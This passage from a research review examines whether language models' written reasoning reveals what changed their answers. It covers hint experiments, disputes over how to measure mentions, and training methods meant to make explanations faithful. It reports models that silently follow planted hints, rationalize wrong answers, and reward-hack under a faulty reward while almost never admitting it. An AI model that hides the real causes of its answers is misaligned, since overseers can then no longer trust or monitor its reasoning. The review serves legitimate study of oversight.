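Anthropic then tested whether more reinforcement learning would make a model mention the hint more often. A model that has to rely on its written reasoning to solve hard mathematics and coding problems might also write down more of what influences it. The researchers continued training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewarding only correct answers. The mention rate at first rose relative to its starting value, by 63% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

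In another experiment they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. When a question asked which of four things increases cancer risk and the hint pointed to "fish", the model wrote a long argument for fish. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not raise it. Jia and colleagues saw something similar in arithmetic training where 75% of the hints were correct. A model could score about 75% by copying the hints. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its reasoning seldom contained the hinted value.

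### Newer models

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints expressed in words or tags changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size.

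| Hint | What it told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
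| Unauthorized access | Someone obtained this answer from a restricted database | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young counted every switch to the hinted answer, so chance could explain some, but not much, of the low figure for consistency hints, which had the fewest switches. If 5% of answers (the top of Chua and Evans's range) had switched at random, and a third of those had landed on the hinted option, about 100 of the 650 cases would be due to chance. Removing them would raise the figure only to about 42%.

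He also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, which are often all that users read. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so these users would usually not learn about the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

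*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including some that are not open-weight, and reports that they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, a much lower rate. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. However, these figures cover all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. In the invented example above, suppose 60 of the 380 chains whose answers did not switch to the hint also mentioned it, perhaps to reject it. Mehta's method would give (36 + 60)/500, or 19%, although the model mentioned the hint in 30% of the chains whose answers did switch. The method would also give a low score to a model that solves the problem without mentioning a useless hint.

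When Mehta asked afterwards whether the models had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. He concludes that they see the hints and choose not to report them, but answering yes doesn't show that a model had noticed the hint's influence while working on the problem. The follow-up question mentions hints, and the original prompt is still in the conversation, where the model can read it again.

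Telling models to look for hints before answering raised the acknowledgment rate to 100%. But in 220 trials without a hint, 68.2% of responses also counted as reporting one. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so if he used the same search there, "I notice no hints" would have counted as a false report. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and led models to follow the misleading hints more often.

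Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The hints indicated the user's preferences. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and the prompt revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

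The researchers checked whether models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to adapt the answer to the user, a stricter test than whether they mentioned the preference. All 15 models did this less often when the information came from a tool output instead of a user message, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference in unreported adaptation for seven models but widened it for four.

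Some of these silent cases may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as following the preference if it took the user's side and the model had been noncommittal without the cue. But each issue had only two sides, so a model that took a position could agree with the user by chance. Answers matched preferences stated plainly in user messages 58% of the time, and preferences the model had to infer from tool outputs 43% of the time. If the tool outputs had less influence, a larger share of the matches would be coincidental, and the mention rate would fall even if the models were equally open about real influences. The direction of the result is consistent across models, but the size of the gaps is less certain.

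### Why the rates differ so much

DeepSeek-R1 appears in four of these studies, and its score ranges from 32% to 95%.

| Study | Hints | Cases counted | What counted as a mention | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Metadata, user's opinion | All questions with a hint | A matching keyword | 32% |
| Anthropic | Six types | Answers that used the hint | Acknowledging that it used the hint | 39% |
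| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Switched answers | Describing the hint's effect on the answer | 59% |
| Young, Claude as judge | Five types | Switched answers | Reasoning that depends on the hint | 75% |
| Young, keywords and three judges | Five types | Switched answers | A matching phrase, or a majority of the judges | 95% |

The last two rows describe the same responses. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to all 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search alone gave a mention rate of 74.4%. Keywords followed by a vote among three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and vote but seventh with Claude.

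The gap in rates was widest for the professor's opinion, where the keywords and vote found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Claude found one in 53.9%. Of the 2,034 cases, 883 were counted as acknowledgments only by the keywords and vote, and two only by Claude. The reasoning in the disputed cases typically names the professor but then presents other grounds for the answer. Claude's stricter verdict better fits the field's definition of faithfulness, because those other grounds are not what changed the answer. However, even a passing reference to the professor is useful to someone watching for outside influence.

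The wording of the hints matters too. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his unauthorized-access hint included an instruction to use the information, while Anthropic's left the choice to the model. This may be why models acknowledged unauthorized-access hints most often in his study, although R1 had mentioned that group of hints less often than average in Anthropic's. METR found that small changes in how a clue appeared could change the result. The two studies also used different questions, and Anthropic found that models mention hints less often on hard ones. R1 itself may have changed between the studies, since Young reached it through an online service that could have updated the model.

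A rise from 39% in one paper to 75% in another is therefore no evidence that models have become more open. Comparisons within a study are safer because the hints and questions stay the same, but they can still depend on the judge, as Qwen3.5-27B's two rankings show.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into low mention rates. They say a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since no readable explanation can include everything. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which left the hint out of their reasoning in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. They then ran other tests on the chains that omitted the hint. With Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one of the written steps changed the answer in at least half of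 the cases they could test, so the chains contained something the model was using.

They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4b, when the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability reached about 0.9 with 16 responses. It hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints. They take the increase as a sign that the model often had the hint in its reasoning but left it out of the text. They argue that if mentions were due to chance alone, the probability would rise similarly for all hints.

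The argument is weak because a low mention rate would produce the same curve. If 13% of responses mention the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. If only 0.1% do, the chance is under 2%, and the curve would look flat. Only 36% of the mentions reported by Zaman and Srivastava's judge were real, and drawing more responses gives it more chances to report a false one. They repeated the unlearning test on chains that contained no words from the hint and got the same result, but they report no such check for the repeated sampling. Users also normally read only one response, so a mention in one of the other 15 doesn't help them.

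Their last experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and *c* and *c*ₕ the chains that the model writes for each. If *p*ₕ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

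The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the hint is added but the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the question has no hint but the chain is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and chain, and 0.45 when only the chain is replaced, the indirect effect is 0.40. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models, even though the chains never mentioned the professor.

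So the chains that didn't mention the hint still carried some of its influence and were not just written to justify an answer the model had already chosen. It is unclear how much of that influence came from the reasoning. Garcia found that small models often copy the answer from the end of a finished chain, and a chain written under the hint's influence may simply state the hinted answer. But even if the whole effect came from the reasoning, these chains would resemble the pencil example, where the false multiplication determined the answer and the reader never learned about the teacher. Zaman and Srivastava show that failing to mention the hint doesn't make the rest of a chain false or useless. Such a chain still omits the factor that decided the answer, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful.

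METR makes a different objection, that the usual hints are too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, some of which the model had to work out, for example by counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. The questions were math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, and the answers were whole numbers, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. To see which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked the models to solve each one without writing any steps.

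In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning might have both omitted the clue and failed to show how the model worked out the answer. This standard is weaker than Anthropic's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7, the response passes because the steps are visible. When METR asked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, models often failed even with complex clues.

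For monitoring, the weaker standard may be enough. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the mathematics problem and the model's response, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue (about 99% even for the simplest clues) and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But the runs with clues were on problems the model couldn't solve, while the others were on problems it could, so o3 may partly have been telling failed attempts from successful ones. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, many of which they otherwise ignored, and this may have made clue use easier to spot.

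These results give good reason to expect visible traces when a model has to work something out in writing. They are much weaker evidence about influences that need no working out. METR warns that a model's reasoning may show no sign that it is taking a job applicant's protected characteristics into account or telling users what they want to hear. The remark "I think it's B" in the question about Mars is an influence of this kind.

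## Training the reasoning to reveal what changed the answer

A remark such as "I think it's B" can change a model's answer without any intermediate steps, so the written reasoning can leave it out. A developer who wants the reasoning to mention the remark has to train for that, and the training needs a way to tell accurate explanations from ones that merely sound right. Developers can use the model's own behavior for this, since human raters can't tell the difference.

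### Predicting a model from its explanation

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Suppose a model decides that a patient doesn't have heart disease and gives the patient's youth as the reason. A reader would expect a different answer for a 70-year-old with the same test results. If the model still finds no heart disease, the explanation has misled the reader.

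Such predictions can serve as a training signal because a program can check them without anyone knowing the true reasons for the answer. The program gives the model the changed question in a new session, where the explanation can't affect the answer, and a second language model takes the place of the reader. The check also remains valid as training changes the model, because it uses the model's current answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how a particular model behaves, so researchers can't write one set of correct explanations and reuse it for every model or stage of training.

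Explanations carry some of this information even without such training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models saw the first case with the tested model's answer and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

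$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 30%. The real scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Some of the shortfall arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. But a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored about 78%, while the model's explanations scored only 36%.

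In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One example was a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the men died both times. Scores were lowest on these dilemmas, at 6% on average, and highest on diabetes, at 43%.

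In a summary of this work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test of the most capable models because the hints change their answers less and less often. They note that Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hints still changed thousands of answers in Young's tests of open-weight models, so they remain useful for some models. But a test based on changes that ought to affect the answer, such as a change to a patient's age, should remain useful for longer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues see training models for simulatability as a natural next step.

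### Removing an influence or admitting it

Two earlier methods used planted hints for training, with different aims. The first, consistency training, tries to stop the hint from affecting the answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions without hints, then added a user's suggestion of a random option and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. In the Mars example, the model would learn to argue for carbon dioxide whether or not the user says "I think it's B".

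They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. When a user suggested the wrong answer, training cut this excess on new tasks by 86%, from 23 percentage points to 3. Control training on the model's own answers to questions without hints reduced it only to 16. Across eight kinds of bias not included in training, the average excess fell by 37%, from 43 points to 27, but the effect varied widely. The excess fell from 36 points to 10 when the prompt contained an example with a wrong answer, but only from 67 to 59 when it contained an argument for the wrong answer.

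This method makes a model's reasoning more faithful by reducing the influence of biases on its answers, not by teaching it to mention them. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 responses that followed a bias and found that the original model mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases and the trained model in none.

Verbalization fine-tuning teaches a model to state what influenced its answer, without trying to remove the influence. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected cases where a hint had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning Llama had written without the hint so that it openly deferred to the hint. They then trained Llama on these edited versions, along with cases where the hint had made no difference, paired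 with reasoning that gave the hint no role.

Turpin and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, the model could earn the reward only by choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. The results are averages over hints that did not appear in the fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning before the faulty reward | Share of influenced answers where the model admitted the influence | Share of all responses that followed a hint without admitting it |
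|---|---|---|
| None | 8%, then 11% after the faulty reward | 9%, then 88% |
| Consistency training | 4%, then 1% | 2.5%, then 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43%, then 94% | 6%, then 6% |

Consistency training worked best as long as nothing rewarded the model for following hints. Under the faulty reward, all three models followed hints at least 99% of the time and differed only in whether they admitted it, which the training did not reward. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already writes about hints will more easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly.

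The 94% comes from hints that the model was trained on during reinforcement learning, so the 43% is a better guide to how it responds to unfamiliar hints. However, Turpin and colleagues report that in another run, the method also performed well on three hints they left out of the reinforcement learning.

Whether to remove an influence or reveal it depends on the influence. If a user's guess about Mars should have no bearing on the answer, a developer would want to remove its effect. But an expert's opinion may be good evidence, and then a reader needs to know that the answer depends on it. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to be consistent across related inputs, makes the same distinction. Training a model to ignore a user's opinion changes its behavior, while training it to describe itself accurately changes the description to fit the behavior, whether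 or not that behavior is desirable.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, make simulatability itself the training target. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, which researchers run to see whether the model's answer changes. Their method has five steps, and they repeat all but the first for up to six rounds. With hints, it works like this:

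1. A program inserts one of six training hints into a question with two possible answers. The counterfactual is the same question without the hint.
2. The model answers both versions, with written reasoning.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the hinted question and the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the question without the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
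4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence explicitly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. The model trains on the faithful and rewritten reasoning as good examples and on the original unfaithful reasoning as bad examples.

For a question *x*, a good example has reasoning *r*⁺ and answer *y*⁺, and a bad one has *r*⁻ and *y*⁻. Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, training minimises

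$$L = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The loss falls when good examples become more probable and bad ones less probable. λ, set to 0.4, gives the bad examples less weight. *R* is larger when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. Hase and Potts check this by also having the simulator predict without the reasoning.

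Making that extra weight very large would encourage the model to follow hints. Reasoning can correct the simulator's prediction only when it would otherwise be wrong, which usually happens only when the hint has changed the answer. Hase and Potts set the weight to 5, which kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the matter minor and answered no, without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The simulator could infer from this that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

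### Why a model can't score well by always confessing

Hase and Potts score the simulator's predictions with a measure called the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies as influenced. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it identifies as uninfluenced. Suppose a hint changes 40 of 200 answers, and the simulator classifies each answer by taking the model's reasoning about the hint at face value.

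| What the model does | Recall | Specificity | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says the hint changed its answer | 40/40 = 1 | 0/160 = 0 | 0 |
| Never says so | 0/40 = 0 | 160/160 = 1 | 0 |
| Says so in 30 of the 40 influenced cases and 16 of the other 160 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 144/160 = 0.90 | 0.82 |

A model that always confesses scores zero because its confessions don't help anyone separate the 40 cases from the 160. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for a model that never confesses, since the simulator would still get 80% of its predictions right.

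### How far the improvement reached

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on hinted questions from MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, and the simulator wrongly flagged the hint as an influence in under 3% of the cases where it had not affected the answer. Training did not improve the simulator's performance when it was given only the answers, so the gain came from the reasoning.

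Prompting helped much less than training did. When Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked and asked for reasoning that would pass it, the G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. On gpt-oss-120b, they report a gain of 27 points from their method and 5 from verbalization fine-tuning. This comparison may understate the benefit of verbalization fine-tuning, since Turpin and colleagues saw its biggest gain during the reinforcement learning that followed.

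Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, in which the model has to produce faithful reasoning by itself before training can reward it. Training with rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on hints not used in training, with 81% against 67%. Reinforcement learning alone lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, but rewriting left it about the same length.

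The improvement was much smaller when the change to the question didn't involve a hint. For these tests, a language model wrote related questions, for example by turning "most" into "least" or asking about a different mineral. Hase and Potts kept those where the tested model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by just giving its own answer. Training improved the simulator's predictions by about 2 points, but there was no gain on MMLU. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, with no help from the reasoning.

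These questions are harder to train on, partly because the rewriter's task is harder. When a question includes a hint, the rewriter can write that the model deferred to the professor, and it succeeded nearly every time. For a general question, it has to find a reason that also holds in the new case, and it succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time.

Training also worked less well on hints that argue against an answer, such as a fake comment from a programmer marking an option as incorrect. These hints changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as hints in favor of an answer did, in 18% of cases compared with 22%. But training raised the G-mean for them only from 53% to 57%, while for hints in favor it rose from 34% to 72%. The model had trained on the same four negative hints and fitted its training examples perfectly, yet did little better on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect the cause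 is language models' general difficulty with negation.

### Transfer between causes and between styles

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards models more directly, without a simulator, for accurately reporting what changed their answers. The method inserts a word or phrase into a question and checks whether the answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's answer about Jordan's motive from helping to taking credit. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions the inserted text when that text changed the answer, or omits it when the answer stayed the same.

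The score is the correlation between influence and mention introduced earlier, from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). After reinforcement learning, the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset they had not trained on. Transfer between types of insertion was weaker. After training only on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases stating a user's opinion, but training only on those phrases didn't improve its score on random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

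In the same paper, fine-tuning the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision raised the correlation between their answers and the truth above 0.66. But when these models explained their decisions, they still struggled to mention the insertions they could identify as influential.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested transfer between styles of explanation. Madsen and colleagues had proposed such a test because improvement across styles would suggest a general ability to explain. To make training examples, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word *w* of a text *x* in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer *ŷ* fell:

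$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the largest drop became the basis for three explanations, each in a different style. An explanation passes the test if changing the text accordingly changes the model's answer in a fresh session. The table gives results for a 13-billion-parameter model on a sentiment task, with "I hate waking up early" as the example.

| Style | Explanation | Passed before training | Passed after training in that style |
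|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The most important word is "hate" | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | The sentence with "hate" blanked out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | "I love waking up early" | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores improved in most settings. On a task about pairs of sentences, however, the 13-billion-parameter model's score for counterfactual explanations fell from 24.3% to 19.2%, for instance. The training examples were also imperfect. When Doi and colleagues checked a sample made for this model and the sentiment task, only 30% to 44% passed, depending on the style, because changing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer.

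Training in one style also improved the others. A model that had learned to name the important word could then blank it out or replace it with one that reversed the answer. This is evidence that the model had learned more than an output format. But all three styles depend on identifying which word matters most, so the model only had to use the same information in a new way. Moving from a professor's opinion to a patient's age requires the model to identify a different kind of cause, and the evidence for that transfer is much weaker.

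### Honesty about causes or a habit of mentioning hints

A model that writes "I will defer to the professor" may be correctly reporting what changed its answer, or it may have learned that such sentences usually follow such hints. The low rate of false confessions shows that the trained model doesn't simply confess after every hint. It can distinguish many of the questions where a hint mattered from those where it didn't. Its success with new hints and datasets also shows that it learned more than a few fixed phrases.

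The model could still make these distinctions without any access to its own computation. If hints mainly sway it on hard questions, it could learn to confess to using a hint whenever a question looks hard. These confessions would often be correct and useful to a reader, but another model trained on the same data might predict the first model's use of hints equally well. Testing for privileged access requires comparing the two models directly.

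In the donut example, the trained model argues for yes, announces that it will adjust, and then answers. The answer may simply follow from the written announcement. If so, training would have moved the decision into the written reasoning, where a reader can see it, without making the model better at reporting influences that act outside the text. Someone monitoring the model benefits either way, but only better reporting would help with influences that the training never covered.

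Chance also affects what the model learns to say, because a random switch to the hinted answer during training earns it a reward for saying that the hint changed its answer. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b on the same MMLU question disagreed 4% of the time, while the training hints changed 35% of its answers and the test hints changed 16%. Random variation could therefore account for up to a quarter of the test hints' apparent effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the same problem about faithfulness tests in general. Hase and Potts mostly had the model pick its most probable next token, which should reduce this variation.

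Another of their experiments suggests that the model learned a narrower skill. They moved the hint to the counterfactual, so the model saw an ordinary question and had to say in advance how a hint would affect its answer. The model had to guess which hint to discuss. If it discussed a comment in the answer key but the changed question cited a professor, its reasoning was useless to the simulator. The test is partly unfair, since no explanation can cover every possible change to a question. But the result suggests that the method works best when the prompt already contains something that obviously needs explaining.

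Gender in GPT-5.2's dilemma was an ordinary detail of the question rather than an obvious hint, so a reader would have learned of its influence only if the model had described how it weighs such details. Hase and Potts's closest tests are the general counterfactuals, where training helped by about 2 points. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on hints and on general counterfactuals, and they conclude that such methods may need a wide variety of examples. A model trained only on hints might therefore admit to following a professor's hint and still justify its choice in the dilemma with a principle it doesn't follow.

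## Training models to answer questions about their own behaviour

A developer can ask a model directly about an influence on its answer instead of waiting for the model to mention it in its reasoning. Suppose a model chose nitrogen in the Mars example after the user wrote "I think it's B". The developer asks, "Would your answer change if this remark were removed?" To find the correct reply to this, the developer reruns the original question without the remark. A developer can build a training set from tens of thousands of such questions and their correct replies.

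Answering a question about a specific possible influence is easier than explaining an answer from scratch, because the model doesn't have to identify the influence itself. It is also less useful, since anyone who can ask the question can usually test for the influence by experiment instead. Researchers use the task mainly to find out whether a model can learn about itself, and where that knowledge comes from.

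### The privileged access test

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access to information about itself, or it may only have learned patterns that another model could learn from the same data. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests this by training two models, A and B, on the same facts about A's behaviour and having both predict what A will do on new tasks. If A's knowledge comes only from the training data, B should predict about as well as A. If A does better, even when B is the more capable model, that is evidence of privileged access.

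The questions were about the short answers a model would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would use to complete a sentence, or say whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options, without first writing out any reasoning. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability could explain one of these gaps but not both. When GPT-4o was given more data about Llama, its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

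In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new facts about itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

They suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the network might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models could not beat a simple guess when asked about properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A network probably can't compose a whole review internally before writing its first word.

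The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, which is the kind of question that matters most for explanations. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two concerns about this work. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. If B does badly only because it is a very different network, a model similar to A might do as well as A itself. A's advantage would then come from similarity rather than from access to its own state.

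### Internal features, swapped activity and hints

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In each task, an "explainer" model learned to answer questions about a "target" model, which was either an unmodified copy of the explainer or a different model.

The first task was to describe internal features. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that tends to appear with a certain kind of input, such as city names. The explainer model received the pattern as if it were a word in its prompt and wrote a description. Another model then used the description to predict where the pattern would be active. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. When the features came from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 45.1 as the explainer and Qwen3-8B scored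 40.6. The gap was wider when the models explained whole snapshots of activity instead of single features, with Llama scoring 49.7 and Qwen 21.1.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 44.6 and 49.3, almost the same as the target. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on the snapshots. Its score rose to 33.8 when the researchers trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activity into the larger one's format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from receiving the activity in a familiar format, which closely related models share.

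The second task was to predict the effect of swapping activity. The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. With Qwen as the target, Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself when the researchers withheld the swapped-in activity, compared with Llama's 54.1% when given it.

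In the third task, Li and colleagues added a hint such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and asked whether removing it would change the target's answer, and to what. They scored the yes-or-no part with F1, which combines the share of real changes that a model catches with the share of its predicted changes that are real, and averaged the scores for "changed" and "unchanged" cases. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score for predicting changes in its own answers from 53.2 to 73.4.

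Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 0.4% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 53.2. If half the answers really change, a model that so rarely predicts a change can score at most about 34. One of the two figures may be wrong. If it is the 53.2, training helped more than the reported scores suggest.

The hint results for the two trained models look different depending on how one reads the table.

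| Explainer | F1 when explaining Qwen3-8B | F1 when explaining Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 58.2 |

Li and colleagues compare each explainer's scores on the two models. Each explains itself better than it explains the other, which they call a different pattern of privileged access. Binder and colleagues' test instead compares the two explainers on the same model. By that test, Qwen has a large advantage in explaining itself, but Llama has none, since Qwen explains Llama at least as well as Llama does. Qwen also got both parts of the answer right for Llama much more often than Llama did, at 33.1% against 18.2%.

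The average of the two self-advantages gives a fairer overall measure. If *S*(Q, L) is Qwen's score when it explains Llama, and so on, then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big([S(Q,Q) - S(L,Q)] + [S(L,L) - S(Q,L)]\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(21.0 - 1.2) = 9.9$$

This cancels out one explainer being better overall and one target being easier overall, as long as those effects are additive. A positive value is some evidence for privileged access. But on one part of the task, predicting the new answer, Llama did no better after training than choosing among the four options at random. Its low score on Qwen may therefore reflect a general weakness at the task more than a lack of access to Qwen.

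### Explanations that follow the model's current behavior

Labels collected before training can go out of date as the model's behavior changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what a model does when that happens. They collected labels from the original model *M*₀ and trained a copy *M* to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

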